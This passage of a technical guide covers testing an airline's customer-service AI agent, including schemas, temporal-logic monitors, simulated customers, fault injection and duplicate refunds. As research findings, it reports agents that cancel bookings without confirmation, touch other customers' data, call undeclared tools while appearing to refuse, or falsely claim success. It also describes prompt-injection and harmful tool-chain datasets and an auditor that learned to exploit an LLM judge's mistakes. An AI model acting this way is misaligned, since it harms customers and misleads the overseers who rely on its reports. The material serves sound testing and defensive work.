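If an implementation accepts 80 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for 72, its declared coverage is 80%, its empirical coverage is 72% and its compliance rate is 90%. The compliance rate matters most to a developer whose schema has been accepted. The OpenAI and Gemini services had low empirical coverage but very high compliance rates, which Geng and colleagues attribute to a strategy of supporting only what works reliably. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of eight datasets. The Guidance project also hosts the benchmark. These results date from 2025, so current versions may rank differently.

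Empirical coverage can overestimate how well an implementation follows a schema. Geng and colleagues generated one output per schema with a small model, so an implementation that ignores a keyword passes if that output happens to be valid. They define true coverage as the share of schemas for which the software permits all valid outputs and no invalid ones. This is difficult to measure because a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs. An implementation that blocks valid outputs is especially hard to notice. If it wrongly forbade digits in `reservation_id`, the model could not write "K7P2" and would have to produce four letters instead, which the validator would accept. The airline should keep its validator and also test whether the model can produce the reservation numbers it needs.

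Researchers disagree about how the constraint affects the rest of the answer. Geng and colleagues found that it improved results on other tasks by up to 4%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports accuracy losses of 1.2 to 25.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The models and tasks differed, so neither result predicts what would happen to the airline's agent, but its testers can find out by running the same cases with and without the constraint.

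### Valid calls with the wrong content

Suppose the customer from the first section asks to cancel K7P2, and the agent calls `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="K7P3")`. K7P3 is another passenger's booking. The call has the right field, type and pattern, so the validator accepts it, and constrained decoding would have allowed every token. The schema contains no information about who is asking or which reservations belong to her.

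The harness could narrow the schema for each conversation. After `find_customer` returns the customer's record, the harness could replace the pattern with a list of her two reservations, `"enum": ["K7P2", "M4QX"]`, and the validator would reject K7P3. Combining this with constrained decoding creates a new risk. If she asks to cancel her sister's booking, K7P3, a model that has already started the call can only choose between K7P2 and M4QX, so it cancels one of her own flights instead. Checking ownership inside `cancel_reservation` avoids this, because the function can refuse the call.

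Several measurements from 2026 separate the form of an output from its content. Verma tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with the expected function and arguments but does not execute it. The models answered with and without a schema constraint:

| Model | Valid form, without → with schema | Correct call, without → with schema | Made no call when none was appropriate |
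|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |

The schema added 0.0 points of correctness for the two models whose calls were already valid. Qwen3-8B's correctness rose by 5.5 points, about a third as much as its share of valid calls did. Verma suggests that the calls behind this gain previously had the right content in a form that the parser could not read, but does not report the individual calls that would confirm it. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally accurate, and only the last column shows that Mistral-7B called a tool in more than half of the cases where it should not have called any. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their error rates do not apply to those models, but a schema has the same limit whichever model writes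 the call.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) shows more clearly when the constraint helps. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters completed 14 tasks. Without the constraint, 78.6% to 100% of each model's outputs matched the schema, and with it every output did. Two of the models wrote prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks. The constraint forced them to write numbers, which also made the content correct.

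In another task, the model had to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without the constraint, because the schema required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one constrained method and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan designed the tasks by hand, and 14 tasks are too few to estimate general error rates. But the missing call closely parallels the one in R5. An agent that cancels a reservation and never calls `issue_refund` has sent only valid calls, and a schema for either tool cannot require a call to the other.

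Larger models make content errors too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from written text, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all supplied as text so that image and speech recognition would not affect the results. Its main measure is value accuracy, the share of expected values that the model reproduced exactly. If the airline expects reservation K7P2 and an amount of $240, and the model writes K7P2 and 204, the output matches the schema but its value accuracy is 50%.

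The best value accuracy was 83.0% for text, 67.2% for scanned documents and 23.7% for recordings. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, matched the schema in 99.3% of cases but got every value right in 46.9%. In one example, the source described a musician as a "country music artist" and the output added the unsupported word "American".

Exact matching overstates some of these errors. "United States" counts as wrong where the expected answer is "American", and so do correct list items in the wrong order. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where possible. Their email addresses end in interfaze.ai and one of the 21 models is Interfaze-Beta, so the ranking may not be independent. Exact matching is still the right standard for a refund amount or a reservation number. For the refund, the harness can compare `amount` in the call with the fare in the reservation record.

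### Testing an agent's published description

An agent card can also match its schema and still misdescribe the agent. If the airline's card lists only flight cancellation, other agents will send it requests on that basis, but the card doesn't prevent the agent from doing other things. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests the claims in an agent's card.

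AgentTrust generates requests that fall within the declared skills, clearly outside them, or just beyond their edge. For an agent that looks up current weather, these might be the weather in Paris, a request to schedule a meeting, and a question about how much snow Boston had last winter. (Red Hat calls the last kind "near-miss queries", which has nothing to do with near-miss runs.) An LLM judge scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the trace is available, the tool also examines which functions the agent called, and this can expose three kinds of violation:

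- The agent acts on a request outside its declared skills, for example by looking up the weather when somebody asks for hiking trails.
- The agent politely refuses a request, although the trace shows that it called undeclared tools first.
- The agent answers a question about today's weather from the model's general knowledge and never calls the weather service.

Using a declared tool for a request outside the agent's skills halves the score for that reply. A single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's whole score to zero. Cards list skills rather than tools, so an LLM judge decides whether a tool belongs to a declared skill, and one mistaken verdict could fail a compliant agent. Red Hat acknowledges that the judge may share the agent's weaknesses. It reports that violations cluster among the borderline requests but publishes no figures.

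AgentTrust also tests only single exchanges. It determines which tools are normal from the agent's responses to requests within the agent's skills. When asked to cancel K7P2, a compliant airline agent looks up the customer and the reservation and then asks for confirmation, as R4 requires. The exchange ends before the agent calls `cancel_reservation`. To find out what the agent cancels, a tester has to continue the conversation and answer the question.

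## Running the agent in a test environment and checking its actions

To test what the airline's agent does after it asks for confirmation, a tester needs a customer who replies and a database where a wrong cancellation harms nobody. The test harness, the code that sets up and scores a test, provides both.

### Setting up a run

R3.1 forbids the agent to cancel an inflexible ticket more than 24 hours after booking. A test of it has five steps:

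1. The harness loads a fresh copy of the airline's tools and database, so that nothing remains from an earlier run.
2. It creates the starting state, here a customer whose inflexible ticket is 25 hours old, and fixes the clock so that the ticket does not age during the run.
3. It gives a simulated customer her email address, her goal and any facts she should mention.
4. The customer and the agent exchange messages until they settle the request or reach a turn limit.
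5. The harness collects the trace and evaluates each constraint, meaning a condition that the trace either meets or breaks.

The tester should write down the expected behaviour before step 4, because otherwise a polite and plausible conversation can influence the verdict. The copied tools also need to omit any checks that the live ones omit. If the real `cancel_reservation` accepts an ineligible ticket but the test version rejects it, the test won't show that the agent can make a forbidden write.

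AgenTest automates most of this. Quan and colleagues had it translate each condition into a database query, such as "the status in the orders table equals delivered". If no record matches, the tool alters one to match. To test ownership, it picks another customer's record and does not give the simulated customer the owner's private details. In 1,503 of 1,512 runs, the simulated customer stated the required facts and made the intended request.

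### Scripted and model-driven customers

A scripted customer sends prepared messages in a fixed order. Scripts are cheap, and the messages are identical in every run, so a different result after an update cannot come from the customer. But the agent may ask its questions in an order the script's writer did not expect. The customer might then send a "yes" meant as a confirmation in reply to "Could you tell me your email address?", and the run would no longer test R4.

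A language model playing the customer reads and responds to each reply, which solves that problem but adds a second source of errors. Quan and colleagues also ran IntellAgent, an older test generator, and had to discard conversations in which its simulated customer leaked its reasoning and revealed the purpose of the test.

As a compromise, AgenTest's default customer is a model that follows a short list of rules. It states its task, supplies facts when the agent asks for them, confirms explicitly when asked, prompts the agent once if the conversation stalls, and leaves once the agent has completed or refused the request. Because it accepts every proposal and leaves at the first refusal, it cannot test how the agent responds when a customer says no or keeps pushing after being refused.

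### Writing R2 and R4 as temporal constraints

R2 and R4 concern the order of events, and temporal logic is a notation for statements of this kind. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a version that can also refer to particular objects and to time limits. The airline needs four symbols:

- □ means "at every event in the trace".
- ∀r means "for every reservation r".
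- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true".
- ⧫ means "at this event or at some earlier one".

The two rules become:

R2: □ ∀r. (open(r) → ⧫ identified)

R4: □ ∀r. (cancel(r) → ⧫ confirmed(r))

The first formula requires the agent to identify the customer before opening a reservation, and the second requires a confirmation of r before every cancellation of r. The second formula omits refunds until the airline decides whether one "yes" covers both writes (R4.3).

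Suppose a customer has two flexible tickets, K7P2 and M4QX. She asks to cancel K7P2 and mentions that she may not need M4QX either. The harness translates the messages and tool calls into facts and evaluates both constraints at each event:

| Event | What happens | Fact | R2 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` returns her record | identified | Holds, nothing opened | Holds, nothing cancelled |
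| 2 | The agent looks up K7P2 | open(K7P2) | Holds because of event 1 | Holds, nothing cancelled |
| 3 | The agent looks up M4QX | open(M4QX) | Holds because of event 1 | Holds, nothing cancelled |
| 4 | The customer writes "Yes, cancel K7P2" | confirmed(K7P2) | Holds | Holds, nothing cancelled |
| 5 | The agent cancels K7P2 | cancel(K7P2) | Holds | Holds because of event 4 |
| 6 | The agent refunds K7P2 | refund(K7P2) | Holds | Holds, no new cancellation |
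| 7 | The agent cancels M4QX | cancel(M4QX) | Holds | **Broken**, no confirmed(M4QX) at any event |

The constraint needs the variable r. Without it, the constraint would only require every cancellation to come after some confirmation, so the "yes" at event 4 would count for both tickets and the run would pass.

Kekatos and colleagues evaluated their formulas with MonPoly, an existing program that searches a log for the violation directly, in this case cancel(r) ∧ ¬⧫ confirmed(r), a cancellation without an earlier confirmation. (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not".)

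The formula for R4 still has a gap. If the customer says yes and then writes "Wait, keep it", her earlier confirmation remains in the past and ⧫ remains true. The operator S, "since", closes the gap:

□ ∀r. (cancel(r) → (¬withdrawn(r) S confirmed(r)))

The right side is true only if she confirmed the cancellation and has not withdrawn it since.

Adding a time window to ⧫ produces rules with a deadline. In one example from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent may export data only if it received consent within the last 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, an export at hour 12 passes and one at hour 48 fails, and after new consent at hour 50 an export at hour 60 passes again. R3.1 has the same form:

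□ ∀r. (cancel(r) ∧ inflexible(r) → ⧫[0, 24h] booked(r))

A person or an LLM judge still has to decide whether an ambiguous reply counts as confirmed (K7P2). AgenTest limits the risk of error by requiring its judge to quote the trace. A program checks that the quotation appears in the trace, and if it doesn't, the verdict stays undecided.

### Choosing the cases

The tester has to choose customers and tickets that give the agent an opportunity to break each constraint. For cancellations, a small set might look like this:

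| Case | Ticket | What the customer does | What would be a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Flexible | Asks to cancel and agrees when asked | Cancelling before she agrees |
| Just inside the limit | Inflexible, 23 hours old | The same | Cancelling before she agrees, or refusing if the airline requires the agent to grant permitted requests |
| Just outside the limit | Inflexible, 25 hours old | The same | Cancelling |
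| Clear refusal | Inflexible, a month old | The same | Cancelling |
| Insistence | Inflexible, a month old | Says that a colleague promised an exception, and asks again after each refusal | Cancelling at any point |
| Change of mind | Flexible | Agrees, then withdraws before the agent has acted | Cancelling |

The tickets at 23 and 25 hours should be otherwise identical, so that only the time limit or chance can explain a different decision. They catch an agent that reads "within 24 hours" as "today or yesterday". A third ticket, exactly 24 hours old, tests the constraint as well as the agent. Kekatos and colleagues describe their rule as requiring consent less than 24 hours old, but the window [0, 24] in their formula also accepts consent exactly 24 hours old.

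Injected tool errors need cases of their own.

### Comparing two runs

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer in advance, for instance because the policy offers "appropriate compensation" for a long delay. A metamorphic test still works in such cases, because it needs only a relation between two runs, such as the earlier one that rewording a request should not change the writes. The tester runs a case, resets the environment, changes one thing whose effect is known, runs the case again and compares the agent's writes. Two more relations suit the airline:

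- If the customer asks for two unrelated cancellations in the opposite order, the final reservations stay the same.
- If the agent must refuse an inflexible ticket because of its age, it must also refuse an older one that is otherwise identical. The tester does not need to know where the limit lies.

In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the rewording relation in their testing tool, AgentEval. While exploring an agent, the tool repeats an earlier request, in the same or slightly different words, and checks that the agent asks the same questions and produces the same result. They do not report separately how often this check fails.

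A mismatch between two runs does not show which one was wrong. It may not be a breach, because R3.2 is only a permission, so a run that cancels and a run that refuses can both comply. The tester can count such a mismatch as a failure only if the airline has made consistency a requirement. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence of compliance, since an agent that always pays twice the correct compensation satisfies all of these relations. Because a model's output varies, the tester should repeat both versions before attributing a difference to the change in wording.

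### What AgenTest found

Quan and colleagues ran each of the 504 testable specifications three times, first with the default customer and then twice with a more difficult one. The difficult customers follow strategies from a library of 67. One consents before the agent has listed the details, another supplies a value that the agent should look up, and others narrowly fail to meet a condition or present a forbidden action as a reasonable need.

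The comparison covered the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, running on two models. Each entry gives the number of distinct specifications the agents broke, with the runs needed per broken specification in brackets:

| Test method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own tasks | 5 (55.6) | 8 (34.8) |
| MANTRA | 6 (110.0) | 12 (55.0) |
| IntellAgent, without telecom | 20 (51.0) | 41 (24.9) |
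| AgenTest | 89 (17.0) | 121 (12.5) |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default customer exposed only six of the 89 broken specifications. It had a third of the runs, but that explains little of the gap, since 1.2% of its runs contained a bug, compared with 7.7% of all runs. AgenTest also records which strategies have worked and chooses them more often. Choosing strategies at random still exposed 84 broken specifications, so this added less. Most of the benefit therefore comes from testing with difficult customers, which a tester can do without the tool.

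The table probably overstates AgenTest's lead. Two of the researchers read every AgenTest run, but they read a competitor's run only if the competitor's own scoring had reported a failure. A breach provoked by τ²-bench's tasks therefore did not count if τ²-bench's scoring missed it. The numbers compare each method's tests and scoring combined.

AgenTest also missed broken specifications that the other methods found, 20 on the first model and 25 on the second. Most appeared in conversations where the customer wanted several things, such as booking a flight and claiming compensation. AgenTest tests one specification at a time so that a failure points to a single rule. The airline needs both conversations that test a single specification and conversations with several requests.

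Only AgenTest caught agents acting on another customer's data, because somebody has to set up such a case on purpose. Comparing final states missed about 60% of the runs with a bug. Some of these runs left the database unchanged. Others, such as those where the agent acted without an explicit "yes", produced a state that a compliant run could also have produced. This strongly supports checking R4 on the trace.

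### Finding the boundaries by talking to the agent

AgenTest needs the agent's instructions and tool definitions. A travel agency that wants to test the airline's agent may have access only to its chat window. AgentEval is designed for this situation and builds a map of the agent from its conversations.

AgentEval first holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations with the agent. A language model labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, such as "request confirmation" or "confirm completion". Whenever one activity follows another, AgentEval draws an arrow between them on a map and records what the customer said in between. It then tests every activity on the map. To test the confirmation step, for example, it repeats the conversation that leads there and then changes it, perhaps by saying yes before the agent has proposed anything. A second model reads the conversation and returns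 pass, fail or inconclusive.

Lin and colleagues tested AgentEval on the four text-based agents of τ³-bench. With at most 50 boundary tests per agent, it covered 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries on average. A model that wrote tests from the same conversations without AgentEval's map covered between 0.6 and 9.6 fewer. The smallest gap, in telecom, is well within the variation between repetitions, so the map helped some agents more than others.

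In one test, the customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking, and the airline agent cancelled it without asking for confirmation. But the tests also raised false alarms. A separate model with access to the agents' source code classified 81 failed boundary runs as real faults, and a manual check confirmed 43. The published false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% were calculated as if all 81 were real, so the true rates are probably higher.

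Because the agents contained few real faults, Lin and colleagues also built mutant agents, which are deliberately broken copies. They changed one rule in the instructions of some copies and made a tool return or write wrong data in others. A test catches a mutant if it passes with the original agent and fails with the mutant. For the airline, a mutant's instructions could omit any mention of confirmation, and a test of R4 that still passes with this mutant has failed to detect the fault.

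AgentEval caught an average of 28.0 of 32 mutants with changed instructions, but only 17.0 of 29 with broken tools. In retail, when a tool returned a wrong value, the agent often worked out the right one from the conversation, or noticed the problem and handed over to a human. These rates are favourable estimates, because the researchers chose faults that would show in the conversation. AgentEval would miss a tool that silently refunds the wrong amount.

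### Training a model to provoke violations

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, which they call an auditor, to play customers who expose policy violations. The training used a simulated flight-booking service with eight tools and 20 policies. Like AgentEval, the auditor had access only to the chat. Each policy had a verifier, a program or LLM judge that checked the whole trace for a breach.

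During training, the auditor received a reward for each violation it provoked:

reward = Σᵢ σᵢ · vᵢ · d(nᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the severity of policy i, from 0.5 to 4, and vᵢ is 1 if its verifier reports a breach and 0 otherwise. nᵢ is the number of reported breaches of policy i so far in the conversation, and d is 1 for the first breach, 0.5 for the second and 0 after that. The auditor therefore earns 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 points for provoking the same breach of severity 4 three times, but 12 for provoking breaches of three different policies of that severity. Other terms rewarded the auditor for reaching new tools and for sounding like a customer.

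Mishra and colleagues compared the trained auditor with other simulated customers, all facing the same agent, and scored the final comparison with programs instead of an LLM judge:

| Customer | Policies found broken, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Scripted | 1 |
| Untrained model with 30 billion parameters | 7 |
| The same model, given examples | 9 |
| Trained auditor with 4 billion parameters | 11 |
| Scripted, with an expert's notes on what triggers each policy | 11 |
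| Cooperative customer with 30 billion parameters | 12 |

The fifth row shows that a script's content matters more than the use of a script, so the first row is not a case against scripts in general. A tester who has worked through the airline's requirements one by one already has something like the expert's notes. The trained auditor still provoked more violations per conversation, and can be useful where nobody has such notes.

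The cooperative customer found one more policy than the auditor because she completed bookings, the only point at which a rule about disclosing the fare applies. The difference is small, and the researchers evaluated only one trained version of each auditor, but it suggests that every test set should include ordinary customers.

The trained auditors rarely got the agent past searching for flights. In their evaluation runs, the agent made a few bookings and no cancellations, so these runs could not have revealed a breach of R3, and the airline would have to mark R3 as "unknown".

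PROBE also finds only the breaches its verifiers can detect, and a bad verifier misleads the training. One verifier was an LLM judge that decided whether the agent had skipped an explicit confirmation, much as a judge for R4 would. As one auditor trained, the number of breaches this judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check confirmed none of them, because the auditor had become better at triggering the judge's mistakes.

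### What the trace has to record

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal constraints on runs that other researchers had recorded, without running an agent themselves. AgentDojo contains prompt-injection attacks, in which text is planted in an email or web page to take control of the agent. STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one. The researchers wrote five general constraints in the same form as R4, requiring an agent to receive approval before it deletes something, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or operates a device.

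The constraints flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider these rates good enough to select runs for human review, but not to block calls.

They attribute the false alarms to the recordings. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The right side of every constraint, ⧫ approved, is therefore always false, and the formula flags every risky action regardless of what came before, as a list of keywords would. In STAC, only three chains contain an approval before the harmful step. R4 can be tested on τ-bench because it has a simulated customer, who gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

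More detailed traces allow more precise constraints. In AgentDojo's banking runs, the researchers flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, and the share of successful attacks flagged fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Only 25 banking runs were harmless, but pooled runs from many models showed the same reduction in false alarms. But an attacker who can write into the trace can fake the history that such a constraint relies on.

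Errors can also arise when a program translates tool calls into facts. The researchers at first identified approvals by matching text in tool names, but the fragment "ack", meant for "acknowledge", also matched unrelated Slack tools. Some read-only lookups counted as approvals too. Each false approval satisfied the constraint, so no violation was reported. After the researchers corrected these and related errors, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

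Kekatos and colleagues conclude that what the trace records matters as much as what the specification language can express. For R4, the airline's trace has to show which reservation each confirmation concerns. For R3, it has to include times. None of the attack recordings did, so the researchers could test their 24-hour rule only on logs they wrote themselves. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that all facts resulting from one tool call need the same timestamp. If the monitor treats them as successive steps, its time windows drift without any error message.

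### Blocking a call before it runs

A monitor can check the same constraints live and block a call before it changes anything. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FORGE, which intercepts each tool call and compares it with formal rules and the events so far. One rule denies `cancel_reservation` when the customer's reason and the reservation do not qualify. FORGE returns the reason for a denial so the agent can try something permitted. On τ²-bench, it denied calls for ineligible requests, missing consent and wrong refund arguments, among other reasons. Average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. The protection depends on the rules being correct, and rules written by a language model can contain extraction errors. If the airline deploys such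 a monitor, the agent system can comply with R3 even when the model tries to cancel an old inflexible ticket. The tester should still count the blocked attempts, because they show how often compliance depends on the monitor.

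## Testing how the agent handles errors

To test R6 (at most two retries, then a handover, and an honest report), the tester has to cause tool errors deliberately, usually with a program that sits between the agent harness and the tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one such program, MCP-Injector. It reads each tool call, alters or withholds the reply when a repeatable schedule calls for a fault, and logs what it did. It can also run without changing anything, so the tester can compare runs with and without faults while keeping the same software in place.

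### Faults and compliant responses

| Fault | What the agent receives | Compliant response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on a read | No reply from `get_reservation` | Repeat the call at most twice, then hand over |
| Explicit error | "Reservation system unavailable" | The same |
| Malformed or partial result | A reservation without its booking time | Read it again, and hand over instead of guessing the time |
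| Stale data | An "active" reservation that the customer has already cancelled on the website | Read the current state just before the write |
| Refused permission | "This account may not issue refunds" | Hand over without looking for another way to pay |
| Rate limit | "Too many requests, try again in 30 seconds" | Wait, then retry at most twice |
| Lost acknowledgement | A timeout, although the payment system has paid the refund | Establish whether the refund exists, or retry in a way that cannot pay twice |

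The tester also has to choose how long each fault lasts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses an injector that intercepts the first call to a chosen tool, and a separate setting determines what happens to later calls. A fault that disappears after one retry cannot show whether the agent stops after two retries. To test the limit in R6, the tester has to make the tool fail three times in a row, and a fourth call is a breach.

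Some errors leave a task half finished. Suppose the cancellation succeeds but the payment system then rejects the refund, so the customer has lost her flight and received nothing. The agent could attempt a rollback, undoing the writes that succeeded, which here means reinstating the reservation. But reinstating it is also a write, so R4 requires her confirmation, and somebody else may have booked the seat by then. Under the airline's six rules, the agent should hand the case over to a human and tell the customer that the cancellation went through but the refund did not.

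### How the airline pays a refund twice

The double refund from the first section starts with a lost acknowledgement, so the agent receives an error for a write that worked:

| Step | What the trace shows | Refunds in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cancel_reservation` for K7P2 succeeds | None |
| 2 | `issue_refund` for $240 times out | One, $240 |
| 3 | `issue_refund` for $240 succeeds | Two, $480 in total |
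| 4 | The agent writes that a $240 refund is on its way | Two, $480 in total |

R6 permits the retry in step 3, but the second payment breaks R5.

If the payment system had failed before paying, the agent would have received the same timeout, and the same retry would have been correct. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect. The agent's next action was the same in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical case, so the agents evidently could not tell whether the write had taken effect.

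Checking for the refund before retrying prevents a duplicate unless the payment system is still processing the original call. If the airline provides a `list_refunds` tool, the agent can call it after the timeout and skip the retry if the $240 refund is listed. If the original call is still processing, the list will be empty, so the agent will retry and both refunds will go through.

Li proves that no amount of checking removes this problem. To guarantee that the refund completes within time T after the timeout when the original call never ran, an agent must call `issue_refund` again. Now suppose the original call does run, but after a delay δ, and new refunds take time λ to appear in the list. If δ > T + λ, the agent reads the same things before its retry in both cases, so it retries in both and pays twice in the second. For example, with T = 30 seconds and λ = 10 seconds, the agent pays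 twice if the original refund goes through after 90 seconds.

Waiting helps if the payment provider guarantees that no call stays in progress longer than some limit Δ. The agent can then wait Δ + λ before it reads. In Li's simulations, waiting two minutes led to the correct number of writes in 99% of runs when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour led to the correct number in only 84% of runs.

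An idempotency key avoids the wait. It is a label that identifies one intended action, and the agent sends it with every attempt:

`issue_refund(reservation_id="K7P2", amount=240, idempotency_key="refund-K7P2")`

The payment system stores the key with the first refund. When a second call arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result and pays nothing, even if the first call was still in progress when the second arrived. This protects the airline from paying twice only if the payment system checks the key and keeps it long enough, and if the retry repeats the key exactly. In Li's tests, 432 retries with the original key after a delayed write produced no duplicates. In two other retries, the agent changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1", and both duplicated the write.

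A schema can make `idempotency_key` a required field, but it cannot compare two calls. The airline must therefore check in the trace that every `issue_refund` call for one reservation carries the same key. It could also let the harness generate the key, so that the model cannot change it.

For refunds, an even simpler option is for `issue_refund` to reject a second refund for the same cancellation, which R5 never permits. The refund tool in Li's simulation does this, so Li's results do not include the airline's exact error.

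An agent harness can prevent duplicate writes without being able to establish whether a write succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of a harness while injecting faults. No live model took part, so the experiment tested only the harness. Among 200 crashes and repeated calls, each of the simpler versions duplicated the write in 117 cases and the full version in none. Xu then switched off the step that checks the target system's records after a crash. The full version still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a successful write, it could not establish whether the write had happened. An airline agent in this position would not issue a refund twice, but it could not truthfully tell the customer whether her refund had gone through. The full version had about one-seventh of the simplest version's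 throughput.

### What to measure

A tester who records only whether the run passed cannot tell a double refund from an unnecessary handover. It is better to keep six counts:

| Measure | Runs to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | The agent completes the task correctly | Runs with a fault from which it could recover |
| Duplicated writes | The agent system makes a write more often than required | Runs with a fault on a write |
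| Half-finished writes | A cancellation has no refund and the agent has not handed over | Runs with a fault after the cancellation |
| Retries beyond the limit | The agent system makes a third retry | Runs in which the tool fails at least three times in a row |
| Correct handovers | The agent hands over and accurately describes what has and has not happened | Runs in which the rules require a handover |
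| False reports of success | The agent claims something that the database contradicts | Runs in which the agent claims success |

The tester should also count handovers that the agent could have avoided. Otherwise an agent that hands over after every error scores well on everything except the recovery rate.

Duplicates are easy to miss. In a case from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned an error, and in one run the agent paid that coworker again. The task's scoring code checked who had received money and that each payment was $200, so it missed the extra payment. The airline should count the rows in the refunds table and, as Li does, count a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it.

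The harness may also retry calls without informing the model. If it repeats each failed call up to three times, and the model makes its two permitted retries, the tool can receive 12 calls while the model's messages contain only three. Testers therefore have to count retries where calls reach the tool. When Li added silent retries, the share of runs with the correct number of writes fell from 72% to 50%.

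An unjustified retry can turn out harmless by luck. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores separately whether a retry was justified and whether it did any harm. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it against duplication, or if reliable evidence shows that the original call has ended without effect and cannot take effect later. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna received a valid key and an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key". It retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Retrying with the invalid key would have caused no duplicate if the original call had failed. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, the model used the valid key 39 times. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly, so the airline would have to test this on its own model.

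### How current agents respond to faults

Li's study is the largest of these, with 25,930 runs of nine models that were available in September 2026. The agents worked on tasks such as billing customers and announcing releases in six simulated services, and a program compared a record of all completed writes with the task. For four of the models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash), Li compared services in which few writes accepted a key with services in which every write that needed one did:

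| Fault | Runs with a duplicate, few keys | Runs with a duplicate, keys available |
|---|---|---|
| The write succeeds but the agent receives a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| The write succeeds but the agent receives a server error | 21% | 6% |
| The write is still in progress at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch succeeds before the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivers the call twice | 74% | 7% |

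Without extra keys, the six strongest models duplicated a write in 0.5% of runs where only the acknowledgement was lost, because they usually read before retrying. When the write was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. A stronger model therefore solves the airline's problem when a read can show whether the refund went through, but a delayed refund requires a change to the tool.

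These rates may be favourable because every task told the agent to do each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read could resolve.

Giving agents a way to check their writes sometimes led to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated 28% of writes that they could check in an up-to-date list, but only 13% of those they could not check. When they could not check, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. If the airline adds `list_refunds`, it should test the tool with a delayed refund as well as a completed one.

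Agents notice stale or corrupted data, which produces no error message, less often than explicit errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, each in a standard and a reasoning version. Most trials contained one injected fault. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible but wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably due to chance. The reasoning versions noticed fewer faults than the standard ones, and an instruction to check every result made no difference. An LLM judge identified the agents' reactions and agreed with a human in 85.9% of a sample.

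Mazumder and Lia (2026) found something similar in *AgentCheck*, where they tested five agents with 12 types of fault. Each agent passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios, and the agents usually failed by confidently using wrong tool output.

Kraishan also shows why recovery needs to be compared with fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout or a wrong value, agreement with a fault-free run stayed within this ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

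Parts of R6 remain unmeasured. Neither Li nor Kraishan tested a fixed limit of two retries followed by a handover. Kraishan came closest, reporting that agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials after a fault, though rarely with identical arguments. Neither study injected a refused permission. Xu injected invalid permissions, but measured whether the harness blocked the action, not how a model responded to the refusal. All three studies used artificial faults, so their results do not show how often a live airline service would lose an acknowledgement.

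### False reports of success

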